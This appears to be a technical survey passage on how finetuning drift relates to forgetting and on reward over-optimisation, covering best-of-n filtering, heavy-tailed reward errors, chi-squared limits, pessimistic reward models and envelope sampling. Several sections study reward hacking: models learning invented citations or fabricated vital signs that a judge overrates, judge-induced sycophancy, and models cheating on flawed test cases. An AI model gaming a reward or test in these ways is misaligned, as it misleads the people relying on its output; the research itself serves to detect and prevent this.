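The link that Shenfeld and colleagues found doesn't follow from this bound, because they measured KL on the new task and forgetting on other tasks. They say they lack a mechanistic explanation. In the digit experiment, training steps that caused more KL on digits also tended to push the weights in a direction that made the network worse at clothing, which may partly explain the link. If large changes on the training task usually harm other tasks in this way, KL on the training task will predict forgetting well on average, but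 a filter could still select data for which it doesn't.

### Trajectory-Mixed Supervision

*TMS* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a looser form of the bound, √(2·KL), which is twice as large and becomes useless once KL reaches 0.5 nats. Its proof doubles the total variation distance, which is necessary for scores between −1 and 1 but not for scores between 0 and 1. The bound uses KL on the prompts that test retained abilities, but Khan, Liu and colleagues, like Shenfeld and colleagues, measured KL on the new task. Their results are therefore further evidence that KL on the new task correlates with forgetting, but they do not test the bound.

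Their method, Trajectory-Mixed Supervision (TMS), aims to forget as little as reinforcement learning does without using a reward:

1. Finetune the starting model in the ordinary way and save ten checkpoints along the way.
2. Have each checkpoint answer every training prompt.
3. Train a fresh copy of the starting model on a mixture of these answers (75%) and the original training answers (25%).

The checkpoints' answers are closer than a stronger model's to what the starting model would write, so the new copy should not have to move as far. The original answers in these experiments came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and were filtered for correctness.

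The table gives accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on MATH-500, one of the training tasks, and on ARC-Challenge and HotpotQA, which test retained abilities. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several passages.

| Training | MATH-500 | ARC-Challenge | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 80.5% | 53.6% |
| Supervised, larger model's answers | 76.4% | 42.7% | 24.1% |
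| Supervised, starting model's own answers | 74.2% | 51.8% | 33.1% |
| TMS | 77.8% | 79.2% | 51.7% |
| GRPO | 77.4% | 80.2% | 53.1% |

TMS came close to GRPO on all three tests, but the result of training on the starting model's own answers matters more for reward-filtered finetuning. A model that imitated those answers exactly would stay where it started, or move only as far as a correctness filter requires, yet the model trained on them lost 29 points on ARC-Challenge. Training on a fixed set of the model's own answers is evidently not enough to prevent forgetting. Overfitting is a likely cause, and TMS may do better partly because it provides up to ten different answers per prompt.

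Some of the loss may be superficial, since Shenfeld and colleagues point out that a finetuned model can score lower on a benchmark because it answers in the wrong format, even if it still has the knowledge. To check for this, they measured how much finetuning changed models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the supervised model 0.56, so formatting is unlikely to explain all of the loss.

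Developers often stop training when the loss on held-out examples of the new task starts to rise. Stopping then would have been too late to prevent most of the forgetting in a run by Khan and colleagues with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Held-out loss on mathematics was lowest at step 1,000. By then, accuracy on ARC-Challenge had fallen from 66.9% to 52.3%, about two-thirds of its total decline by step 5,000. Khan and colleagues connect forgetting to the later rise in held-out loss, but only about a third of the decline happened during that rise.

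They also found that models with higher KL from the starting model forgot more. The methods fell into two groups, with the supervised baselines high on both measures and GRPO and TMS low on both. A trend across such different groups doesn't show that KL can predict which of two similar filters, such as best-of-8 and best-of-16, would cause more forgetting.

### Predicting drift before training

Both studies measured KL after training. SAFE-DRIFT (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) predicts it beforehand and uses the prediction to select training examples. Developers provide a large pool of candidate examples, a small set of examples of the ability they want to improve, and a set of reference prompts on which the model should not change. Off-target drift is the KL on the reference prompts, with the source model as the first argument.

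For a small change Δ in the model's weights, this KL is approximately

½ · Δᵀ F Δ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix. It describes how strongly a change in each direction of weight space would alter the model's answers to the reference prompts. Because F depends only on the source model, developers can calculate it before any finetuning:

1. Sample answers to the reference prompts from the source model and calculate the gradient of each answer's log probability. These gradients give an estimate of F.
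2. Calculate the gradient of the training loss for every candidate and the average gradient for the target examples.
3. Find the weight change that most improves the target ability while keeping predicted drift below a budget, ρ, and the length of the step below a second limit. When both limits bind, the best direction is −(F + αI)⁻¹g, where g is the target gradient, I is the identity matrix and α depends on the two limits.
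4. Choose a fixed number of candidates whose combined gradients best reproduce that change, then finetune on them as usual.

Suppose the target gradient has equal components along two directions, and a step along the first causes 25 times as much drift as the same step along the second. If F is 25 and 1 in these directions and α = 1, the planned change is 13 times as large along the second as along the first. The method compresses the gradients to between 80 and 640 dimensions to keep the calculation manageable.

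The budget ρ limits only the planned change in step 3. The selected examples may not reproduce that change exactly, and the prediction assumes one training step, while real training takes many. Jung and colleagues therefore say that ρ does not guarantee a limit on the finetuned model's drift, and they recommend choosing it by measuring drift on held-out reference data. In their medical experiment, the listed budget was 1 and the measured KL was about 4.

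### How well the predictions held up

Jung and colleagues tested SAFE-DRIFT mainly on 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models. When they varied the budget and other settings, the predictions tracked measured KL well. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when both put the runs in the same order, was 0.967 for medical questions and 0.670 for emotional-support conversations.

The budget predicted lost performance less reliably. For medical questions, looser budgets went with larger losses on the reference tests (rank correlation 0.483). For emotional support, they went with better reference scores (−0.735). In that setting, SAFE-DRIFT had the highest KL of the four methods compared (0.391) but also the largest gains in school mathematics and general knowledge.

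Predicted drift was also poor at comparing selection methods. In a programming experiment, SAFE-DRIFT had the lowest predicted drift on all five models but the lowest measured KL on only two, including one tie. On the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, its predicted drift was about 47 times lower than that of DSIR, which selects examples whose wording resembles the target set, but SAFE-DRIFT's measured KL was slightly higher, at 0.0127 compared with 0.0110. This resembles over-optimisation of a proxy, because a method that selects data for low predicted drift may favour examples whose drift the prediction underestimates.

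The medical experiment compared SAFE-DRIFT with the selection methods DSIR, LESS and Prismatic. The LESS and Prismatic runs included a KL penalty on reference text in the training loss. LESS selects examples whose gradients point the same way as the target's, and Prismatic selects examples with varied gradients.

| Method | Change on medical test (points) | Change on reference tests (points) | Measured KL |
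|---|---|---|---|
| DSIR | +3.6 | −8.1 | 4.210 |
| SAFE-DRIFT | +3.4 | −3.5 | 4.003 |
| LESS with KL penalty | +2.1 | +0.7 | 1.974 |
| Prismatic with KL penalty | +3.0 | +0.9 | 1.534 |

The gap in KL between SAFE-DRIFT and DSIR is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was about 0.5. Prismatic with the penalty had by far the lowest KL and gained almost as much on the medical test. A team that can change its training loss might therefore do better with an ordinary KL penalty on reference prompts.

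In the programming experiment, SAFE-DRIFT outperformed replay, the common practice of mixing reference examples into the training data. It raised the share of problems solved in one attempt by 13 points, compared with at most 5 for the replay methods, and had a lower KL than any of them.

### Averaged token KL and the bound

Jung and colleagues warn that the KL in their penalty is a per-token average, not the KL of a whole answer. They measure it along existing reference text instead of answers sampled from the source model.

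Confusing per-token KL with whole-answer KL makes the √(KL/2) bound look much stronger than it is. An average of 0.0127 nats per token appears to limit the change in any score to 8 percentage points. For a 200-token answer with that KL at each token, the whole-answer KL is 2.5 nats, and the bound exceeds 100 percentage points, so it doesn't limit the change at all.

### Using the budget with a reward filter

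None of SAFE-DRIFT's four main experiments used a reward model to select data. The candidates came from existing datasets on programming, medicine, emotional support and general instructions. Developers would need several further results before they could rely on SAFE-DRIFT's budget to control a reward filter.

The prediction would have to work on the model's own answers. The gradient of log probability averages to zero over a model's unfiltered answers, so any predicted change comes from the filter or from sampling noise. The noise could be large with only one kept answer per prompt. A suitable test would compare predicted drift with whole-answer KL for filters from best-of-4 to best-of-64. It should include several epochs and repeated rounds, since Jung and colleagues warn that their one-step approximation may fail when drift accumulates.

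Developers would also need human or gold-reward scores on the training task at each budget. With a reward filter, the target gradient would come from answers the reward model prefers, so the method would treat the reward model's errors as part of the goal. If the reward model overrates long answers, SAFE-DRIFT could let answers to the training prompts grow much longer, as long as answers to the reference prompts were unaffected.

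The tests should also cover abilities missing from the reference set, because the predicted drift doesn't include changes in them. Some evidence suggests that protection can extend to these abilities. When Jung and colleagues left a social-bias test out of the reference set in the medical experiment, the score on that test still rose by 4.6 points, while it fell under three of the four other selection methods.

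Finally, at the same true quality, the budget would have to preserve more ability than simpler controls such as a smaller n, fewer training steps or a KL penalty on the reference prompts.

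## Rare outputs that the reward overrates

A proxy reward can be accurate on almost everything the source model writes and badly wrong on the rest. Suppose one source answer in 1,000 is bad, perhaps because it invents a citation, and the proxy gives all the good answers one score and all the bad answers a single higher score. A reviewer who reads 100 source answers has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong, but repeated filtering on the proxy soon makes bad answers common.

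### Three rounds of best-of-16

Best-of-16 returns a bad answer whenever any of the 16 draws is bad, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%. If each finetuned model imitates its filtered data exactly, two rounds are equivalent to best-of-256 and three to best-of-4,096.

| Rounds of best-of-16 | Bad answers | Drift from the source (nats) | Drift from the previous round (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
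| 0 | 0.1% | 0 | – |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 22.6% | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 98.3% | 6.71 | 1.38 |

A developer who measured KL after every round would get some warning, because KL reaches 1.03 nats after the second round, when more than three quarters of the answers are still good. But the first round adds only 0.03 nats, even though it makes bad answers 16 times more common. Each bad answer has a log ratio of 2.77, but bad answers are only 1.6% of the output, so they contribute little to the average.

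The warning would be weaker with a real reward, which also ranks the good answers. If no rewards tie, the best-of-n formula gives a drift of 1.84 nats after one round, whether or not any bad answers exist. The shift towards bad answers accounts for 0.03 nats of that and can't be detected from the total alone. Sampling error can also hide the shift. Even when all good answers tie, 100 fresh answers from the round-one model have a 20% chance of including no bad ones, and the estimated drift is then slightly negative.

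The collapse happens when the bad answers' probability under the source model, multiplied by the equivalent n, approaches 1. If only one source answer in a million were bad, the share of bad answers would be 0.4% after three rounds, 6.3% after four and 65% after five. Rarer bad answers therefore delay the problem by a round or two but don't prevent it.

### Limits on KL and on the density ratio

A KL limit gives weak protection against rare events. The earlier formula for the smallest drift needed to reach a given accuracy also applies to rare events, with the event in place of a correct answer. Under a limit of 1.84 nats, a policy can give about 16.5% probability to an event that the source model produces once in a million answers. Best-of-16 has the same drift when no rewards tie, but it makes any answer at most 16 times as probable, so it produces the event at most 0.0016% of the time.

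The two limits differ because KL depends on the log of the density ratio. An event that is a million times rarer still, at one in a trillion, adds only about twice as much KL per unit of probability, so the same limit of 1.84 nats would let a policy produce it 7.6% of the time. A limit on the density ratio caps each output's probability at a fixed multiple of its probability under the source model. It also limits KL, since a policy whose density ratio never exceeds 16 cannot have a KL above log 16, or 2.77 nats. A KL limit above zero does not imply any fixed limit on the density ratio.

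The density-ratio limit holds for the selected data, but the finetuned model can exceed it. A model that overfits a few kept answers can make them millions of times more probable. Developers can look for such changes by defining a kind of answer, such as one with an invented citation, and comparing how often the source and finetuned models write it. This only catches failures they have thought to look for. They can't rely on the largest density ratio in a sample instead, because harmless changes in wording also produce enormous ratios over a long answer.

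### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that even an extremely tight KL limit can allow a huge proxy reward with no real improvement. They treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The result depends on the tail of the proxy reward's distribution, meaning how quickly very high scores become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

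Their proof builds a policy that rarely writes answers with extreme scores. It raises the probability of answers scoring above t to c/t, so the average reward rises by roughly c or more. The KL cost is about

(c/t) × log(1/source probability of scoring above t).

With a heavy tail, the log grows more slowly than t, so a large enough t makes the KL divergence as small as desired. The table shows the KL divergence needed to raise the average reward by about 5 in this way for three kinds of tail.

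| Source probability of scoring above t | t = 100 | t = 10,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 0.49 nats | 0.0095 nats | 0.00014 nats |
| e⁻ᵗ | 4.8 nats | 5.0 nats | 5.0 nats |
| Normal distribution | 250 nats | 25,000 nats | 2.5 million nats |

In the heavy-tailed case at t = 1,000,000, the policy produces an extreme answer five times in a million and otherwise behaves like the source model. If true rewards are normally distributed, a drift of 0.00014 nats can change the average true reward by at most 0.017 standard deviations. The proxy reward therefore rises a lot while true quality barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic because optimisation fails to improve true quality, although the model need not become worse than its source.

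The theorem applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and each step of generation adds a token. It doesn't require the error to be independent of true quality. It shows only that such policies exist, and training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues think that in practice reward and KL would more likely grow together. They note that a model with a limited answer length has finitely many possible answers, so its rewards cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. The result still matters if rewards follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values.

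Best-of-n can't produce these policies in one round, since it uses only the ranking of rewards. Heavy-tailed errors can still make strong selection ineffective, as Kwa and colleagues show for a threshold that rises without limit. Suppose true quality is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the proxy adds an independent error that is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³. A filter that keeps answers scoring above 2 gives an average quality of 0.93. The average falls to 0.29 with a threshold of 10 and to 0.03 with a threshold of 100, even though the KL divergence of the selected data from the source model is then 13.8 nats. At high thresholds, an answer needs a huge error to pass, and good and bad answers are almost equally likely to have one. If the chance of an error above x is e⁻ˣ instead, average quality stays at 0.76 for every threshold from 1 upwards.

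Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward of the optimal policy without limit if true reward and error are independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit.

### Evidence on real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

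Random sampling rarely produces extreme rewards, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, and its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. For Starling, the search did not find the combination of high reward and low KL divergence that the theorem describes.

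These results suggest that reward errors are light-tailed too, but they don't prove it, and two reward models from 2024 or earlier are a small sample. Bad answers can also take over without heavy tails, as they do in the three-round example, where the proxy has only two possible scores. The encouraging theorem doesn't apply there because it assumes that errors are independent of quality, and this proxy overrates only bad answers. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption seems not to hold in practice. Developers should therefore worry about which answers a reward model overrates, as well as how large its errors can be.

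### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n weakens selection by sometimes choosing an answer other than the top-scoring one. Developers draw n answers and pick one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × reward). At λ = 0, each of the n answers is equally likely to be picked, which reproduces the source model. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, show that with rewards scaled from 0 to 1 the drift is at most

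log( n / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−λ)) ).

The number inside the log is also the largest factor by which the method can multiply any answer's probability. For ordinary best-of-n, that factor is n. It is lower here because even an answer with the highest reward is chosen over n − 1 answers with the lowest reward with a probability of only 1/(1 + (n − 1)·e^(−λ)). For n = 16 and λ = 1, the factor is at most 2.45, which limits drift to 0.90 nats. The factor never exceeds e^λ, however many answers developers draw.

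If the bad answers in the three-round example get a reward of 1 and the good ones get 0, three rounds of soft best-of-16 with λ = 1 raise the share of bad answers to 1.5%, compared with 98.3% for ordinary best-of-16. Soft best-of-16 also limits the growth of rare excellent answers, which slows useful progress. Ordinary best-of-2 would do slightly better here, with 0.8% bad answers after three rounds and an eighth as many samples. The practical advantage of soft best-of-n is that developers can adjust λ finely after they have drawn and scored the answers.

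Aminian and colleagues also explain why softer selection tolerates rare errors. Their bound on lost quality for ordinary best-of-n at large n depends on the largest error the proxy makes on any answer. For soft best-of-n, the corresponding quantity is

(1/λ) · log( average of exp(λ × squared error) ),

where the average is over source answers. If the proxy is off by 1 on one answer in 1,000 and right on the others, this equals 0.0017 at λ = 1 and 0.17 at λ = 8, and approaches 1 as λ grows. The bound itself is too loose to set λ. It also multiplies the square root of this quantity by a factor that grows when the proxy's favourite answers are rare. In this example it always exceeds 1, which is already the largest loss possible.

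In their experiment, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model answered prompts designed to elicit harmful text. The researchers used a strong or a weak reward model to select among up to 256 answers, and a language model judge supplied the true reward. With the weak reward model, best-of-n got worse at large n, and softer selection reduced the decline. The effect was small, because the plotted harmlessness scores ranged only from about 0.48 to 0.52. With the strong reward model, the plot's scale extended to about 0.85, so a better reward model mattered far more than the choice of λ.

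### Choosing n from true labels

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes HedgeTune, an algorithm that estimates the best n from one set of labelled answers. Unlike the earlier method for finding the peak, it assumes no particular law. It works as follows:

1. Sample a pool of source answers and give each one a proxy reward and a true reward.
2. Replace each proxy reward with its quantile, u.
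3. For a candidate n, predict quality under best-of-n by weighting each answer's true reward by n·uⁿ⁻¹, the density ratio derived earlier.
4. Find the n at which the slope of predicted quality is zero.

For soft best-of-n, the slope is zero when true reward and proxy rank are uncorrelated among the selected answers. Developers can therefore raise λ until this correlation falls to zero.

The paper also introduces best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and keeps the best of that many answers. For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the result is almost identical to the KL-regularised optimum, with at most 0.007 nats of extra drift at the same average reward. The method still limits the density ratio, since no answer becomes more than μ + 1 times as probable, and developers can vary μ continuously.

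HedgeTune relies on a theorem that quality either changes steadily in one direction or has a single turning point. The theorem holds if true quality changes direction at most once as proxy rank rises, but the paper wrongly claims it for any bounded true reward. For example, suppose an answer is good if its proxy rank is between the median and the 99th percentile, or in the top 0.01%, and bad otherwise. The share of good answers under best-of-n rises from 49% at n = 1 to 92% at n = 8, drops to 10% at n = 1,000 and is close to 100% at n = 100,000. Developers can avoid relying on the theorem by plotting predicted quality over the whole range of n they might use.

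The first test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a proxy that matched the true reward except at the top of its range, where the researchers reversed the relationship. HedgeTune found the peak for both best-of-n and best-of-Poisson. When the scores of the top 5% of answers were reversed, tuned soft best-of-n gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50. The second test trained 44-million-parameter proxies on labels from a larger reward model, which also supplied the true reward. Where quality peaked and then fell, the researchers found a good setting with an ordinary search over parameter values. For a proxy that always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting was λ = 0, which leaves the source model unchanged.

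This second test had true rewards for 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, or about 10 million answers. That is too many labels to collect from people, and a smaller pool can miss rare errors entirely. In the three-round example, a sample of 500 labelled source answers would include no bad ones 61% of the time. In those cases, HedgeTune would predict no decline at any n.

### Chi-squared limits

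The chi-squared divergence of the new model from the source is

Σ P(y)²/Q(y) − 1,

with P as the new model and Q as the source. It equals the average density ratio over the new model's answers, minus 1. Because it averages the ratio itself instead of its log, it reacts much more strongly to rare answers that have become common. Over the three rounds of the example it is 0.22, 51 and 966, while KL is 0.03, 1.03 and 6.71.

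Without ties, best-of-n has a chi-squared divergence of n²/(2n − 1) − 1, which is 7.26 for n = 16. The table shows the highest probability that a policy could give to a rare event under each of three limits, all set at or above what best-of-16 can reach.

| Source probability | KL at most 1.84 nats | Chi-squared at most 7.26 | Density ratio at most 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 36% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
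| 1 in a million | 16.5% | 0.27% | 0.0016% |
| 1 in a billion | 10.5% | 0.0085% | 0.0000016% |

A chi-squared limit also makes a reward model's ordinary accuracy more informative. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the proxy's error on the new model's answers is at most

√( (1 + chi-squared) × mean squared error on source answers ).

If the proxy is off by 1 on one in 1,000 of the source model's answers and exact on the rest, its mean squared error is 0.001, and a chi-squared limit of 7.26 keeps its average error on the finetuned model's answers below 0.10. KL and the mean squared error together give no similar guarantee. The chi-squared limit also rules out the heavy-tailed construction if the errors have finite variance. The policy that gained about 5 in reward at a KL of 0.00014 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 25 million.

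With a chi-squared penalty, an answer's density ratio grows linearly with its reward, rather than exponentially as it does with a KL penalty. If the penalty is β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, overrating an answer by 10β adds 10 to its density ratio, provided the ratio was already above zero. A KL penalty with weight β would instead multiply the answer's relative probability by about 22,000.

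In an earlier version of *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) credit *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* with proving that best-of-n over-optimises at large n when the reward's error is fixed, and with proposing a chi-squared framework as the remedy.

Independent tests have not shown a clear advantage for the chi-squared penalty. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, compared several methods for training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. A direct method built on a chi-squared penalty won 39.2% of comparisons with human summaries, against 40.2% for PPO with a KL penalty and 38.8% for DPO. On a film-review task it scored 92.8%, between 91.8% for PPO and 95.0% for DPO. Xu and colleagues also tried the sampling method from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* but did not report its win rate, which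 was low. They could draw only 64 samples per prompt, compared with 8,192 in the original work, and thought this probably understated the method's performance.

Chi-squared is also hard to measure for a finetuned model. A KL divergence of 20 nats implies an average density ratio of at least 485 million, and a few samples can dominate the estimate. A chi-squared limit is most practical when developers can calculate chi-squared from the filter.

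### Pessimistic reward models

Xu and colleagues' own method, PET, changes the reward so that overrated answers lose their advantage. It starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats three steps:

1. Find the best-of-n winners under the current reward.
2. Lower the winners' average reward relative to answers from a reference policy.
3. Penalise the reward model for getting worse at predicting the human comparisons it was trained on.

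Step 2 lowers the scores of good and bad winners alike. Step 3 counteracts this where human comparisons support a high score, so scores should fall most where the data provide little evidence.

With the pessimistic reward, best-of-n summaries beat human summaries 36.6% to 39.2% of the time for n between 16 and 128. With the original reward, the range was 28.4% to 34.2%. A language model judged the comparisons, so human judges might not have found the same improvement.

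The researchers then trained models with PPO, with and without a KL penalty.

| Reward | KL penalty | Win rate | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The last row is good evidence that a large KL divergence needn't mean poor answers, since a fixed limit of 20 or even 100 nats would have rejected the model with the highest win rate. However, the ordinary reward with a KL penalty did almost as well with less than a tenth of the drift. The case for a pessimistic reward is therefore that it can replace the penalty, because the gain in quality on summarisation was negligible. The gain was larger on the film-review task, where the pessimistic reward reached 98.3% and PPO with the ordinary reward and a KL penalty reached 91.8%.

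PET can correct an overrated answer only if that answer appears in its own samples. With n = 64, bad answers make up 6.2% of the winners in the three-round example, so PET's samples would often include them. If their source probability were one in a million, only about one winner in 16,000 would be bad, but later optimisation might still reach these answers.

### Labelling the answers that optimisation would favour

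When developers have a small budget for expert labels, labelling the optimised model's answers can expose errors that labelling the source model's answers would almost certainly miss. In the three-round example, 20 labelled answers from the source model would have a 2% chance of including a bad one, compared with more than 99% for 20 answers from the round-two model.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, turn this idea into a method called envelope sampling. They assume that the errors of a language model judge stay within set limits. For each possible answer, they consider the highest probability it could reach if the judge's scores changed within those limits and the model were optimised against the new scores. Sampling answers in proportion to that probability gives the envelope distribution.

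Developers first optimise a temporary model against the current judge. They sample answers from it and randomly accept or reject each one, with a higher chance of accepting answers to which the temporary model assigns less probability. Experts label the accepted answers, and developers use the labels to correct the judge. They can then train the original source model against the corrected judge.

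The theory uses density ratios to explain why the location of the labels matters. The model trained on the corrected judge falls short of the best achievable KL-regularised objective by at most

(1/2β) × largest density ratio × variance of the judge's remaining error,

where β is again the price of drift. The variance is over the answers chosen for labelling. The density ratio compares the policies that optimisation might produce with the distribution those answers came from. If optimisation can make an answer common but the labelling distribution rarely produces it, the ratio is large and the guarantee is weak. The envelope minimises the largest ratio in the worst case.

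For long answers, the method may differ little from labelling the temporary model's ordinary output. Its acceptance rule depends on the probability of the whole answer. When all answers are extremely improbable, the rule treats them almost equally, unless developers assume that the judge can make very large errors. However, Dandapanthula and colleagues found that the reweighting was necessary when the judge overrated several kinds of bad answer by different amounts.

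They tested envelope sampling on clinical notes, which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. An 8-billion-parameter model judged how complete the notes were. Its rubric rewarded recorded vital signs, such as blood pressure, so the judge overrated notes with made-up ones. The researchers labelled eight notes, used another model to rewrite the rubric based on those labels, and trained the note-writer with DPO. The table shows the results after 128 updates, averaged over three runs.

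| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Rubric revised using source samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Rubric revised using envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope samples prevented the damage but raised quality by only 0.007 over the untrained model. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the labels and the final quality scores in place of physicians, so the experiment shows that the note-writer avoided errors GPT-5.6 Terra could recognise, but not that physicians would find the notes safer.

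The second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered trivia questions after the user had expressed belief in a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement. The researchers limited the model to two answers, the correct one and the user's, so they could calculate the optimised policy exactly. The source model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimising against the judge raised this to 37.7%. That increase requires an average drift of at least 0.67 nats, which many KL limits would allow.

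After 256 labels, the optimised model was still wrong more than 33% of the time when the labels were on source samples, but only 2.1% of the time when they were on envelope samples. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the source model. In this experiment each label corrected the judge only on the exact answer labelled, so a judge that generalised from its labels would need fewer.

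The main weakness is that developers must assume limits on how much the judge's errors vary and how far apart they can be, and Dandapanthula and colleagues concede that this assumption usually can't be verified. Labels on the temporary model's answers can show that a limit is too small, but a few labels cannot rule out a much larger error on an answer nobody has sampled. The theory also assumes that training reaches the KL-regularised optimum exactly, which doesn't happen in real finetuning.

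### Data sampled under a different prompt

A carefully filtered dataset can do harm even when it contains no bad answers. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which every kept answer was acceptable but the prompt had changed between sampling and training. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with one wrong test case each, and an instruction that encouraged it to cheat to pass the tests. A cheating answer contained code written specially for the wrong test. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, filtered again and checked many of the results by hand, which left 146 examples.

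They then removed the instruction and trained several models on the honest answers. GPT-4o cheated more often after training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often cheated before training, cheated less. But all the models cheated more than they did when trained with the instruction kept.

The reasoning before the code may explain part of the effect. Half of the kept examples mentioned a test case in their reasoning, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. Training may have taught the models to think about passing tests even though the final code was honest. The researchers agreed that training on the code alone would be a valuable check but had not yet done it.

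The experiment raises the question of which distribution KL should be measured from. A calculation based on the filter gives the drift from the model with the cheating instruction. During training the model sees the plain prompt, so the relevant source is the same model without the instruction. If a share w of the sampled answers passes the filter, the drift from that source is

log(1/w) + average of log( probability with the instruction / probability without it ),

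with the average taken over the kept answers. Suppose 80% pass, and the instruction makes each kept answer more probable by 0.05 nats per token over 300 tokens. The filter accounts for 0.22 nats and the change of prompt for 15.

Developers can calculate the second term by scoring each kept answer twice with the source model, once under each prompt. A large value would mean that the training data differ substantially from what the model would write on its own. To find out whether the difference is harmful, they would still have to read the reasoning and test the trained model under the plain prompt.
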